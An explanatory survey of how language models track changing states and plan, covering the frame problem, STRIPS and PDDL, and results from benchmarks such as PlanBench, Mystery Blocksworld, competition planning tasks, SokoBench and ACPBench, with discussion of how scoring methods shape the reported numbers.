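# How well language models track states and predict the effects of actions

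## What it takes to follow a changing situation

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. When people use one to plan deliveries, move files or edit a database, each action changes the situation for the next. The model therefore has to keep track of the few facts that change at each step and the many that stay the same. Researchers measure this ability in small artificial worlds where a computer program can calculate the right answer. The concepts behind their tests come from reasoning about action and change, a branch of artificial intelligence that goes back to the 1960s. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field.

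### Three blocks on a table

The field's standard teaching example is a set of toy blocks. In Lascarides's *Lecture 16c*, from a University of Edinburgh course, cube-shaped blocks sit on a table, at most one block can rest directly on another, and a robot arm moves one block at a time. Suppose block A is on block B, and B and C are on the table.

A *state* is all the facts that hold in a situation at one moment. A *fluent* is a fact that actions can make true or false, such as "A is on B". Three blocks give twelve fluents: six about one block resting on another, three about a block standing on the table, and three about a block being clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. Five of the twelve are true at the start, the same five that UT Austin's *STRIPS operators for a robot arm* lists as its sample state. The arm now moves A onto C.

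| Fluent | Before | After | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is on B | true | false | changed |
| A is on C | false | true | changed |
| B is on A | false | false | persisted |
| B is on C | false | false | persisted |
| C is on A | false | false | persisted |
| C is on B | false | false | persisted |
| A is on the table | false | false | persisted |
| B is on the table | true | true | persisted |
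| C is on the table | true | true | persisted |
| A is clear | true | true | persisted |
| B is clear | false | true | changed |
| C is clear | true | false | changed |

The move changed four fluents and left the other eight unchanged. *Persistence* means that whatever an action does not affect stays as it was. This applies to fluents that are false as well as those that are true. For example, B was not on C before the move and is still not on C after it.

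A *precondition* is a fact that must hold before an action can take place. Middlesex University's teaching page *The Blocks World* lists three preconditions for moving a block from one place to another: the block is at the starting place, the block is clear, and the destination is clear. It also lists four effects, which for this move are the four changes in the table. A *direct effect* is a change stated in the description of the action itself.

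A shorter description of the same world could list only the two changes in where A rests and add a general rule that a block is clear whenever nothing is on it. The changes to "B is clear" and "C is clear" would then be *indirect effects*, or ramifications, which follow from a direct effect through a further rule about the world. Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024) use such rules in *ActionReasoningBench*, a test of language models in which "clear" depends on "on" and a further property, "stable", depends on "clear". Kakas and Michael faced the same choice when they modelled a zoo in *Modeling Complex Domains of Actions and Change*. An animal that moves carries its rider along, and the rider's new position can be described as a direct effect of the move or as a consequence of the rule that riders are where their animals are. So whether an effect is direct or indirect depends on how the world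 is described. The difference matters for a language model because copying "B becomes clear" from a prompt is easier than deriving it.

### The frame problem and its companions

People take it for granted that B stays on the table when A moves, but formal logic can't conclude this without a statement to support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving it gives it a new position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, it follows that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving changes colours. Adding a separate statement for every such non-effect solves this, but requires almost M × N statements for M actions and N properties. Listed case by case, the 18 possible moves with three blocks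 produce 60 changes and 156 non-changes across twelve fluents, and the 900 moves with ten blocks leave more than 95,000 non-changes. A single default, that facts stay as they were unless something changes them, would be shorter. Classical logic can't express a default with open-ended exceptions, because in it a new statement never cancels an old conclusion. Logics that do allow exceptions had other difficulties. In the Yale shooting problem, which Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues recount, someone loads a gun, waits and shoots. A rule that only minimises unexplained changes also accepts a history in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and the victim lives. Finding a compact and correct statement of persistence is the *frame problem*, which dates from 1969.

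Two other problems accompany it. The *ramification problem* is how to describe an action without listing everything it changes, directly or indirectly. In an example from Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, flipping a switch lights a bulb, the bulb lights the room, and someone can now read there, but nobody would mention reading in a description of the switch. A careless default that facts persist makes this worse, because "nobody can read in this room" would also stay true unless a rule overrode it. The *qualification problem* is that actions depend on preconditions nobody lists. The switch works only if no war has cut the power line to the house, and A moves only if nobody has glued it to B. The list of such preconditions has no natural end, and Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues attribute them to the gap between any model and the physical world. Test designers avoid the problem by stipulating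 that the prompt includes every precondition.

### Persistence by convention

Planning programs took a more practical approach. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described a problem solver for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Each action has preconditions, a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete. To apply an action, the program checks the preconditions, copies the current state, removes the facts on the delete list, inserts those on the add list and leaves the rest of the copy unchanged. For the move in the table, it deletes "A is on B" and "C is clear", adds "A is on C" and "B is clear", and keeps the other three true facts, which the action doesn't have to list. The program uses logical proof only to answer questions within one state, such as whether a precondition holds.

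The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) follows the same convention, so a fact that an action's effects leave out keeps its truth value. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) wrote its manual, *PDDL*, for a planning competition, so that different programs could work on the same problems. In PDDL, an effect that makes a fact false is a negation rather than an entry in a separate delete list. According to ANU's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, the initial state lists the true facts and every other fact is false by definition. Five statements are therefore enough to fix all twelve fluents above.

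Versions of the blocks world differ, so a step in one set of results may not be the same as a step in another. In Chalmers' *4 Op-blocks world*, a PDDL file, the arm has its own fluents and four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. Moving A onto C takes two of these actions, and in the state between them the arm is holding A and A is not on anything.

The convention gives the right answer only if the list of effects is complete. If the list omits the two changes to "clear", B stays "not clear" after the other changes are applied, even though nothing is on top of it. Nilsson and Fikes recognized this problem in 1970. Their program might infer from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other, and it has to drop that conclusion when one of them moves. They therefore stored each derived fact with the basic facts it was derived from. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues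 describe a cleaner two-stage procedure. The program first updates the basic fluents, which actions change directly, and then recomputes the derived ones from the general rules.

Logicians eventually found a similarly compact method within logic. In 1991 Raymond Reiter proposed one axiom for each fluent, giving the exact conditions under which it is true after any action. In the blocks example, A is on C after an action if and only if the action put A there, or A was already there and the action did not move it. The number of axioms then grows with the number of fluents, rather than with the number of fluents times the number of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved". The design of a language model that reads rules in English doesn't guarantee that it will keep unaffected facts unchanged, so experiments are needed to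 test whether it does.

### Four questions about the same blocks

Deciding whether an action can be done requires checking its preconditions against a single state. At the start, for example, A can move onto C, but B cannot because A is on top of it.

*What does the action change?* Moving A onto C changes four fluents. This question also concerns a single step, and a prompt can give the current state directly as a *snapshot*, so the model doesn't have to work it out from earlier actions.

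*State tracking* means working out the current state from an initial state and a sequence of actions. If *s*₀ is the initial state and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the actions, then each state is *s*ₜ = *prog*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ), where *prog*, short for progression, applies one action. A solver that gets 99% of single steps right, and whose errors are independent and never cancel, has the correct state after 64 steps only about 53% of the time. Some tests cover only *entity tracking*, which is tracking where named objects are or what properties they have.

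*Planning* means finding actions that reach a goal, which adds a search over possible actions. Suppose the goal is "B is on C". The shortest plan moves A off B to the table and then moves B onto C, although the goal does not mention A. Moving A onto C would also free B, but it would cover C, where B has to go. A solver could predict the result of both moves correctly and still choose the wrong one. It could also recall a familiar plan without working out any of the states in between.

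Researchers often report these abilities under one heading, but a model can score very differently on them. Handa and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, questions that required written-out answers after a single action. It correctly answered 82.5% of those about the effects of an action, 73.3% of those about the full state, and 27.1% of those about which actions were possible. The standard errors were about six points, so the difference between the two higher scores may be due to chance, but the drop to 27.1% is not. Part of that drop probably comes from the form of the question, since many items asked for a list of every possible action. This requires checking the preconditions of every action, which is much harder than answering a question about one action, such as "can A move onto C?"

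### How a program marks the answer

In all such tests a program applies the rules, so no human has to judge what happened. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) runs a simulator through a complete series of changes to a grid and compares a model's answer with the result, value by value. Handa and colleagues used three programs for eight planning domains written in PDDL. A planner produced action sequences, a validator confirmed that they worked, and a logic solver computed the states along the way and which actions were possible or impossible in each.

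This makes the reference state correct relative to the rules, but errors can still enter when the problem is put into English and when the answers are graded. *ActionReasoningBench* translated the domain descriptions into English by hand and used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to rephrase the questions. The same model graded most of the free-form answers, because one state can be described in many ways. Xu and colleagues avoid using a language model as a grader by requiring a fixed output format, but the model being tested can then lose the point for an answer that the program cannot read.

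*Exact match* counts an answer as correct only if every part of it is correct, while fact-by-fact scoring gives credit for the share of facts that are right. A solver that ignores the move and returns the initial state of the three blocks gets eight of twelve fluents right, or 67%, but scores zero on exact match. In a world of ten blocks, moving one block from the top of another onto a third changes four of 110 fluents, so the same solver scores 96% fact by fact. Copying the initial state scores higher the more of the world an action leaves unchanged, so a fact-by-fact score means little without the score that copying would get. On the grids of Xu and colleagues, copying would get about half of the cells right after 64 events.

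The score also depends on which facts are counted. If only the five facts that are true after the move count, copying the initial state gets three of them right, or 60%. Scoring the fluents that should have changed separately from those that should not is more informative. Copying then gets none of the four changed fluents right and all eight of the others, while a solver that changes too much does well on the first group and poorly on the second. Xu and colleagues separate the two groups by comparing the initial state with the final one, so a value that changes and later changes back counts as unchanged. If A moves onto C and then back onto B, for example, the final state is the same as the initial one, and copying gets every fluent right.

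Exact-match scoring penalizes one wrong fact as much as a hundred, so two models with equal scores may differ widely in how many facts they get wrong. An exact match also becomes harder to achieve as the state grows, even if the chance of error on each fact stays the same.

### Answering at once or in reasoning mode

A language model can answer immediately, or it can run in *reasoning mode*, where it writes intermediate steps before it answers. The difference matters more for state tracking than for most tasks, because a model that answers immediately cannot write down the intermediate states. In reasoning mode, it can record the position of every block after each action, so it can work through a history of fifty moves one at a time, starting each from a state it has already written down. A good score in this mode is evidence that the model can carry out the procedure in writing, but it does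 not establish that the model could find the final state without the notes.

Studies also differ in how much reasoning they allow or encourage. Xu and colleagues requested high reasoning effort from every model that offered the choice. One of their six models, MiniMax M2.5, always reasons before it answers. They gave the models no tools and capped reasoning and answer together at 128,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Under exact match, a model that runs out of tokens before it states an answer gets zero, the same score as for a wrong state. Handa and colleagues used prompts that either encouraged step-by-step work or supplied three solved examples. They ran o1-preview, an OpenAI model built to reason at length, only on the questions about indirect effects, because it cost six times as much as GPT-4o.

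## Blocksworld plans, from PlanBench to competition tasks

With *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) at Arizona State University turned the blocks world into a standard test for language models. They argued that most claims about planning by these models rested on everyday tasks, where it is hard to tell whether a model has worked out a plan or remembered it. They took their problems from the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs, and used software to check every plan.

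### How PlanBench sets and marks a problem

Each prompt starts by explaining in English the preconditions and effects of four actions (pick up, put down, stack and unstack). It then gives a solved example, followed by a new starting arrangement and a goal. The model writes a list of actions, one per line. A parser converts the list into PDDL, and a validator called VAL executes it from the initial state. A plan of any length passes if every action's preconditions hold when it is executed and the goal holds at the end. The main set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, and their shortest plans range from 2 to 16 actions.

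In one sample problem, the red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. Four actions are enough: unstack yellow from orange, put yellow down, pick up orange, and stack orange on red. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, gave a six-action plan that also moved the red block to the table before stacking orange on it. The goal didn't require this extra move, but the plan passed because it was valid.

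Suppose a solver puts the yellow block on the red block instead of on the table, and fails to record that the red block is no longer clear.

| Action | Legal? | True state afterwards | Solver's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from orange | yes | orange is clear, the hand holds yellow | correct |
| Stack yellow on red | yes | yellow is on red, red is not clear | still lists red as clear |
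| Pick up orange | yes | the hand holds orange | still lists red as clear |
| Stack orange on red | no | – | – |

The third action can be executed because it doesn't involve the red block. The fourth has an unmet precondition, so VAL rejects the whole plan. The solver made its mistake at the second action, where it missed a direct effect. A pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish this kind of failure from a poor choice of moves or a miswritten block name.

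### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the 600 problems to successive OpenAI models. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-3 solved 6, GPT-3.5 solved 37 and GPT-4 solved 206, or 34%. After further training on 1,000 other Blocksworld problems with their plans, GPT-3 solved 122.

PlanBench also includes a plain state-tracking task, in which every action is legal. GPT-4 got 191 of 600 right (32%), and InstructGPT-3, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, got 4 right. GPT-4 was no better at following a given plan than at making its own. But the two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the tracking task requires predicting the whole resulting state, while a planning goal can be a single fact.

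Writing down the state did not clearly improve GPT-4's score, though it should have if losing track of the state was the problem. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues gave GPT-4 an example in which every action came with the state before it, the reason the action was legal and the state after it, and asked for the same notes in the answer. The score rose from 206 to 214, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

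In a second check, Valmeekam and colleagues graded GPT-4's plans by looser rules. They ignored every precondition, so any action was legal, and also ignored every effect that makes a fact false. Under these rules, a plan fails only if some fact in the goal was false at the start and no action in the plan makes it true. Many of GPT-4's plans still failed because they lacked a necessary action, so better state tracking alone would not have fixed them.

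### Mystery Blocksworld

An *obfuscated task* keeps the rules of a problem but replaces its meaningful names with random strings. A planning program handles both versions the same way because it doesn't use the names' meanings. If a language model scores lower on the obfuscated version, its success on the original depended at least partly on those meanings.

PlanBench includes two versions of Blocksworld that rename the actions and predicates. One uses random strings, and the better-known one, Mystery Blocksworld, uses misleading English words. Picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down "succumb", stacking "overcome" and unstacking "feast". A clear block has "province", a block on the table has "planet", an empty hand is "harmony", and a block "craves" the one beneath it. The prompt still states every precondition and effect. GPT-4 solved 26 of the 600 Mystery problems and 12 of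 the 600 with random strings, so the misleading words were not the main difficulty.

An earlier paper with the same main title, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), includes one of GPT-3's failed plans. Translated back, the problem starts with A on B and D on C, and the goal is to have C on A. GPT-3's plan was to pick up A, put down A, unstack C from A and stack A on C. The first action is illegal because A is on B, and only a block on the table can be picked up. The third requires C to be on A, which is the goal, and the last would put A on C, the reverse of the goal.

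In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tried to close the gap by adding the dictionary to the prompt. They reasoned that a model able to combine steps could translate a Mystery problem into ordinary blocks, solve it and translate the solution back. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the problems. They and their colleagues took such results as evidence that the models matched patterns and did not reason.

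The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. A drop shows that names helped the models, but names probably help people too. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues tested people only on the simplest of their domains, where people did much better than the models, so there is no human score on Mystery for comparison.

### What o1 changed

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, which work in reasoning mode. The table shows how many of 600 problems each model solved, with and without a solved example in the prompt. A dash means the papers report no result.

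| Model | Blocksworld, one example | Mystery, one example | Blocksworld, no example | Mystery, no example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 37 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 206 | 26 | 210 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 289 | 8 | 356 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 346 | 19 | 329 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 284 | 21 | 376 | 5 |
| o1-preview | – | 247 | 587 | 317 |

Models before o1 got better at ordinary Blocksworld problems but barely improved on the Mystery version. Then o1-preview solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the Mystery ones. In case the Mystery wording had leaked into training data, it was also tested on a new set that used random strings, and it solved 224 of those problems (37%). The drop from 53% to 37% may be partly due to format, because the new prompts were in PDDL instead of English. GPT-4 had solved 210 ordinary problems stated in English but only 106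 stated in PDDL.

In a longer study, *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested the limits of o1-preview on 110 larger problems with ordinary names, 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 actions. The model solved 24%, mostly problems that needed fewer than 28 actions. It is unclear how much of the low score was a failure to plan. The preview version seemed to have a cap on its reasoning, since the amount it wrote levelled off as problems got longer. When a checker sent its errors back for correction, o1-preview reached 98% on the same problems.

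They also changed 100 small problems so that no plan could reach the goal. OpenAI had claimed when it launched o1 that the model could recognise such cases. o1 recognised 27 of them as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19, and wrote out a full plan for the other 54. Each of those 54 plans had to contain an illegal action or miss the goal, so checking it step by step against the stated rules would have exposed the error. With random strings, o1 recognised 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

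The improvement was expensive. Running a hundred problems cost about $42 with o1-preview, compared with 65 cents with GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a classical planning program that searches through possible states, solved all 600 problems regardless of wording, taking about an eighth of a second for each on a personal computer.

### 360 competition tasks

By 2025, problems with five blocks no longer separated the best models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used harder problems. They took eight domains from the 2023 planning competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, which lowers the risk that a model had seen them in training. The Blocksworld tasks have between 5 and 477 blocks, and some plans have more than a thousand actions.

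Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked the result. Three classical planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, ran on the same tasks, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each. LAMA is the usual baseline in such studies, and the other two each won a track of the 2023 competition. The paper's current version adds Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model from Google.

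| Solver | Blocksworld (of 45) | Blocksworld, obfuscated | All domains (of 360) | All domains, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 28 | 28 | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 26 | 26 | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 29 | 29 | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 | 161 | 142 |
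| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, 11 more than the best planner, and GPT-5 matched LAMA. GPT-3.5 solved none. The comparison includes no Claude models and no GPT or Gemini models newer than GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, such as GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

The lead of 11 depends heavily on the choice of domains, as the breakdown shows.

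| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches and allergies) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting tiles) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (a lift and its passengers) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary vehicles) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
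| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting and using tools) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (deliveries) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |

In Childsnack and Spanner, where the same few actions repeat many times, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu by 36 tasks. In the other six domains together, it solved 156 tasks and the planner solved 181. Gemini's overall lead of 11 tasks in 360 is also small enough for luck to matter, since each task was attempted only once. GPT-5 solved ten times as many tasks as GPT-4.1, which OpenAI also released in 2025, and that gap is too large for luck to matter much.

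The planners still use far fewer computing resources. They run on a single processor core and often finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-card memory to run.

### When the model recognises the puzzle

For the obfuscated tasks, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every action, property and object name with a random string. DeepSeek-R1 then solved 41% fewer tasks, GPT-5 26% fewer, Gemini 3 Pro 13% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. GPT-4.1 went from 20 solved tasks to none. Meaningful names still help, but removing them lowered the newest model's performance much less than it lowered o1-preview's on five-block problems.

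A model can also identify a familiar puzzle from its rules alone. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it consistently recognised four of the eight obfuscated domains: Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport. Once it recognises Sokoban, for example, it can draw on whatever its training contained about Sokoban, which the obfuscation was meant to prevent.

Gemini 3.1 Pro never named the other four domains in its reasoning, so they provide a comparison. Its score there fell from 141 to 134, with losses of 4, 1, 1 and 1. In the four domains it recognised, its score also fell by seven tasks, from 104 to 97, so recognition gave no visible advantage. If the model had been relying mainly on recall, its score should have fallen much more in the domains it didn't recognise.

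One weakness in this argument is that Google's public interface shows only a summary of the model's reasoning, according to the company's documentation, so a name missing from the summary could still have appeared in the full text. The evidence also covers only one model. GPT-5 lost 30 of 73 tasks in the domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised and 23 of 132 in the others, but the study has no reasoning text from GPT-5 that could help explain the difference.

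### What a valid plan proves about state tracking

A validator checks only the facts that a plan depends on. The four-block problem with the red and orange blocks has 25 fluents: twelve for one block being on another, four each for a block being on the table, clear or held, and one for the hand being empty. The shortest plan has four actions and so five states, counting the first, which makes 125 entries in a complete record. The plan depends on ten of them, nine preconditions and the goal. A solver could have any of the other entries wrong and still pass.

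The planner also chooses its own actions, and this choice determines which facts it needs. Corrêa and colleagues found that the Gemini models often solved Blocksworld by moving every block to the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. After the first stage, every block is clear and on the table, whatever the starting arrangement. The model has to read the order of blocks in the starting and goal towers, but it never has to work out a complicated state from a long history of moves. This works just as well with hundreds of blocks. The plan may be longer than necessary, but that doesn't matter when any valid plan counts.

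When someone else chooses the moves, the solver can't avoid tracking the blocks, even if they move back and forth between half-built towers. A model could therefore write a valid plan for a hundred blocks and still fail to say where the blocks are after a hundred moves that it did not choose. Questions about a single state, such as those in the benchmark ACPBench, can also cover facts that a plan never uses.

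Some domains, such as Sokoban, have no safe state to return to. The player pushes boxes through a walled grid and can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, compared with 34 in Blocksworld. Scorpion Maidu had a smaller drop, solving 22 in Sokoban and 29 in Blocksworld.

The models produced several valid plans with more than 200 actions, and GPT-5 wrote one with 1,729 for the lift domain. A single illegal action would have made any of these plans invalid, so they are evidence that a model can apply the rules consistently over hundreds of steps, at least along a sequence of actions it chose itself.

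### Shortest plans

A demand for the shortest plan takes away the freedom to unstack everything. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, a study from Google DeepMind, measured how close Gemini 3 Pro comes to it. They built problems in which a few target blocks lie buried in towers and have to end up in one new tower. In most of them no two targets start in the same tower, so a formula gives the length of the shortest plan:

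*C* = 2 × (number of blocks lying on top of targets) + 2 × (*k* − 1)

Here *k* is the number of targets. Each covering block takes two actions, one to unstack it and one to put it down. Each target except the bottom one takes two more, one to pick it up and one to stack it.

The smallest problem in the hardest series has 50 blocks in six towers, and the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks sit above block 3 and three above block 16. Each move takes two actions, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions. Moving every block to the table first would take 90 actions. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a valid 22-action plan. Its reasoning summary lists the blocks above blocks 3 and 16 in order and includes no moves for the other towers.

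The study has four series of growing difficulty. LAMA had 60 seconds for each problem.

| Series | What grows | Problems | Valid plans, Gemini 3 Pro | Of these, shortest possible | Solved by LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge | towers, heights and targets together | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| Harvest | towers, one target in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| High Towers | height of twelve towers, one target | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
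| Interleaved Harvest | towers, two targets in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |

Bohnet and colleagues write that Gemini 3 Pro follows the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision". That is a fair description of its valid plans in the first three series, where 38 of 43 were as short as possible. But across all four series, the model found no valid plan for 113 of 174 problems. The main text gives its success rate on Interleaved Harvest as about 58%, but the detailed results show 18 of 50, or 36%.

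The comparison with LAMA is also less favourable to the model than it looks. Corrêa and colleagues gave LAMA 30 minutes, and it solved 28 of their 45 Blocksworld tasks. The tower problems in this comparison also don't need a general search. Their shortest plans follow from a one-line formula, so a short program written for them could solve every one.

These results are consistent with the habit of unstacking everything, which wastes few moves when the goal involves most of the blocks. Gemini 3 Pro avoided doing this when the goal involved only two blocks out of fifty and unstacking everything would have been obviously wasteful. Even its shortest plans needed little state tracking, however. The model identified the blocks above each target, moved them to the table and stacked the targets, and the blocks it put down never got in the way.

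Interleaved Harvest is closer to a real test because each tower contains two targets, one above the other. According to Bohnet and colleagues, the shortest plan moves the upper target directly onto the growing tower as soon as it comes free. The planner therefore has to track how much of the new tower has been built by then. Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plan in only 5 of 50 problems. Its other valid plans were mostly 25% to 35% longer than the shortest, which Bohnet and colleagues attribute to clearing the towers less efficiently.

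Some of its plans for the largest problems broke off early, including one that stopped after 16 actions when 1,614 were necessary. In High Towers, ten of its failed plans had exactly the right number of actions, but VAL rejected them, so each either contained an illegal action or didn't reach the goal. One wrong block name in a plan of several hundred actions would be enough to make it fail.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 47 tokens of reasoning for each action in the shortest plan, however large the problem. Bohnet and colleagues see this as a sign that the model works through the moves one after another, but acknowledge that it could also be repeating a fixed pattern without following the state. To test whether the blocks vocabulary mattered, they restated the problems as operations on a graph, with nodes and links in place of blocks and towers. The number of valid plans barely changed: 14 against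 16 in the Grand Challenge, 13 against 14 in Harvest, and 14 against 13 in High Towers.

### A corridor with one box

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) removes nearly all the planning from Sokoban. Its maps are corridors one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The only solution is to keep walking in the same direction. Corridor lengths range from 5 to 100, with four orientations for each length. The models attempted every map eight times, and their answers were scored by exact match.

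DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B did well on short corridors, declined once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and failed almost completely on the longest. This seems surprising given that models have produced valid Blocksworld plans of several hundred actions. Monti and colleagues attribute the failures to difficulty with counting. The map is drawn in text characters, so a long wall is a row of identical # signs that the model has to count. In Blocksworld every block has its own name, so a model can copy the names in order without counting.

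Monti and colleagues suggest that miscounts compound with length, as single-step errors do in state tracking. A 2% chance of a miscount at each square would leave a 60% chance of a correct answer for 25 squares and 13% for 100. Compounding doesn't explain everything. GPT-5-mini had an unexpected peak at length 50, which they attribute to memorised examples. Some answers also got the state wrong, leaving the player on the goal square as if the box weren't there. Others repeated the same step until they reached the 32,768-token limit.

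The paper describes the 25-move decline as a possible "fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity", but later scores are evidence against this. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested other models without aids on the corridors of length 90 to 100. GPT-5 solved 34%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 78% and Gemini 3 Flash 76%, while GPT-5-mini had averaged about 13% in the original study. By the same calculation as before, an error rate of roughly 2% per square would produce GPT-5-mini's score, and about 0.3% would produce those of the two Gemini models. La Malfa and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as a judge in much of their work, including for unaided PlanBench scores on Mystery Blocksworld of 33% for GPT-5.4 and 97% for Gemini 3 Flash, so their figures are less certain than those from a validator.

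## ACPBench: questions about one state at a time

In *ACPBench*, Kokel, Katz and colleagues at IBM Research (2024) broke planning into its component questions to try to separate the possible causes of a failed plan. They wrote questions for 13 domains, including Blocksworld, Alfworld (a household simulation) and Swap (a new domain in which people trade possessions). Most questions include a description of the current state.

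### Eight questions about a ferry

In one domain, a ferry carries cars between locations, one car at a time. The possible actions are to board a car, debark a car and sail.

*Applicability* is the question of which actions are possible now. Suppose the ferry is at location l0 with car c2 on board, and the only other location is l1. The only possible actions are to debark c2 at l0 or sail to l1. No other car can board, because the ferry is full.

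*Progression* is the question of what an action changes. If the ferry debarks c2 at l1, "the ferry is empty" and "c2 is at l1" become true, "c2 is on the ferry" becomes false, and all other facts stay the same.

The other six tasks look further ahead or concern a whole plan.

| Task | Question | Ferry example |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Can this fact ever become true? | A car can never be on the ferry and at l0 at once |
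| Action reachability | Can this action ever become possible? | Sailing from l0 to l0 never can |
| Validation | Where does this sequence of actions first fail? | At boarding c2, if c2 is already on the ferry |
| Justification | Which steps of this plan are unnecessary? | Sailing to l1 and straight back |
| Landmarks | What must become true in every plan? | A car that has to cross must at some point be on the ferry |
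| Next action | Which action brings the goal closer? | Boarding a car that has to cross |

### From multiple choice to open answers

The original benchmark, published at the AAAI conference in 2025, has the first seven tasks and uses only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark by looking up the answer. The format also let the designers ask only about facts whose status they could prove. There is no known fast method for deciding whether an arbitrary fact is reachable, but any fact that comes true during a known sequence of actions is reachable.

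For progression, Kokel and colleagues drew on four groups of facts: those that become true, become false, stay true or stay false. One question in IBM's *ACPBench* repository is whether car c4 will be on the ferry after the ferry sails from l0 to l1. Car c4 is waiting at l1, so the answer is no both before and after the trip. Such questions directly test whether a model can identify facts that an action leaves unchanged.

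Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right and a quarter of the multiple-choice ones. A planning program also has no list of answers to choose from, since it has to generate the possible actions itself. Kokel, Katz and colleagues therefore rewrote the questions to require open answers and added the next-action task in *ACPBench Hard* (2025), which they presented at ICLR in 2026. Its progression question requires two lists, one of facts that become true and one of facts that become false. Persistence now matters only indirectly, because a model fails if it lists an unaffected fact as changed.

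For applicability and progression, the checker compares the model's lists with stored ones. Other questions have several right answers, so the checker sometimes has to run a planner. If a model answers that a fact can never become true, the planner looks for a plan that makes it true, and the answer is wrong if the planner finds one. A next action is correct if it shortens the shortest remaining plan by exactly one step. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proved that one fact on a stored list of wrong landmark answers was actually a landmark.

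### One missing action

The applicability example above is a real test item with 20 cars, seven of them waiting at l0. Counting every combination of cars and locations gives 84 conceivable actions: 40 boardings, 40 debarkings and 4 sailings. The table compares the benchmark's exact-match score with two more lenient measures. Overlap, or Jaccard similarity, is the number of actions on both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number on at least one of them.

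| Model's list | Exact match | Overlap | Actions classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debark c2 at l0, sail to l1 | 1 | 100% | 84 of 84 |
| Debark c2 at l0 | 0 | 50% | 83 of 84 |
| Debark c2 at l0, sail to l1, sail from l0 to l0 | 0 | 67% | 83 of 84 |
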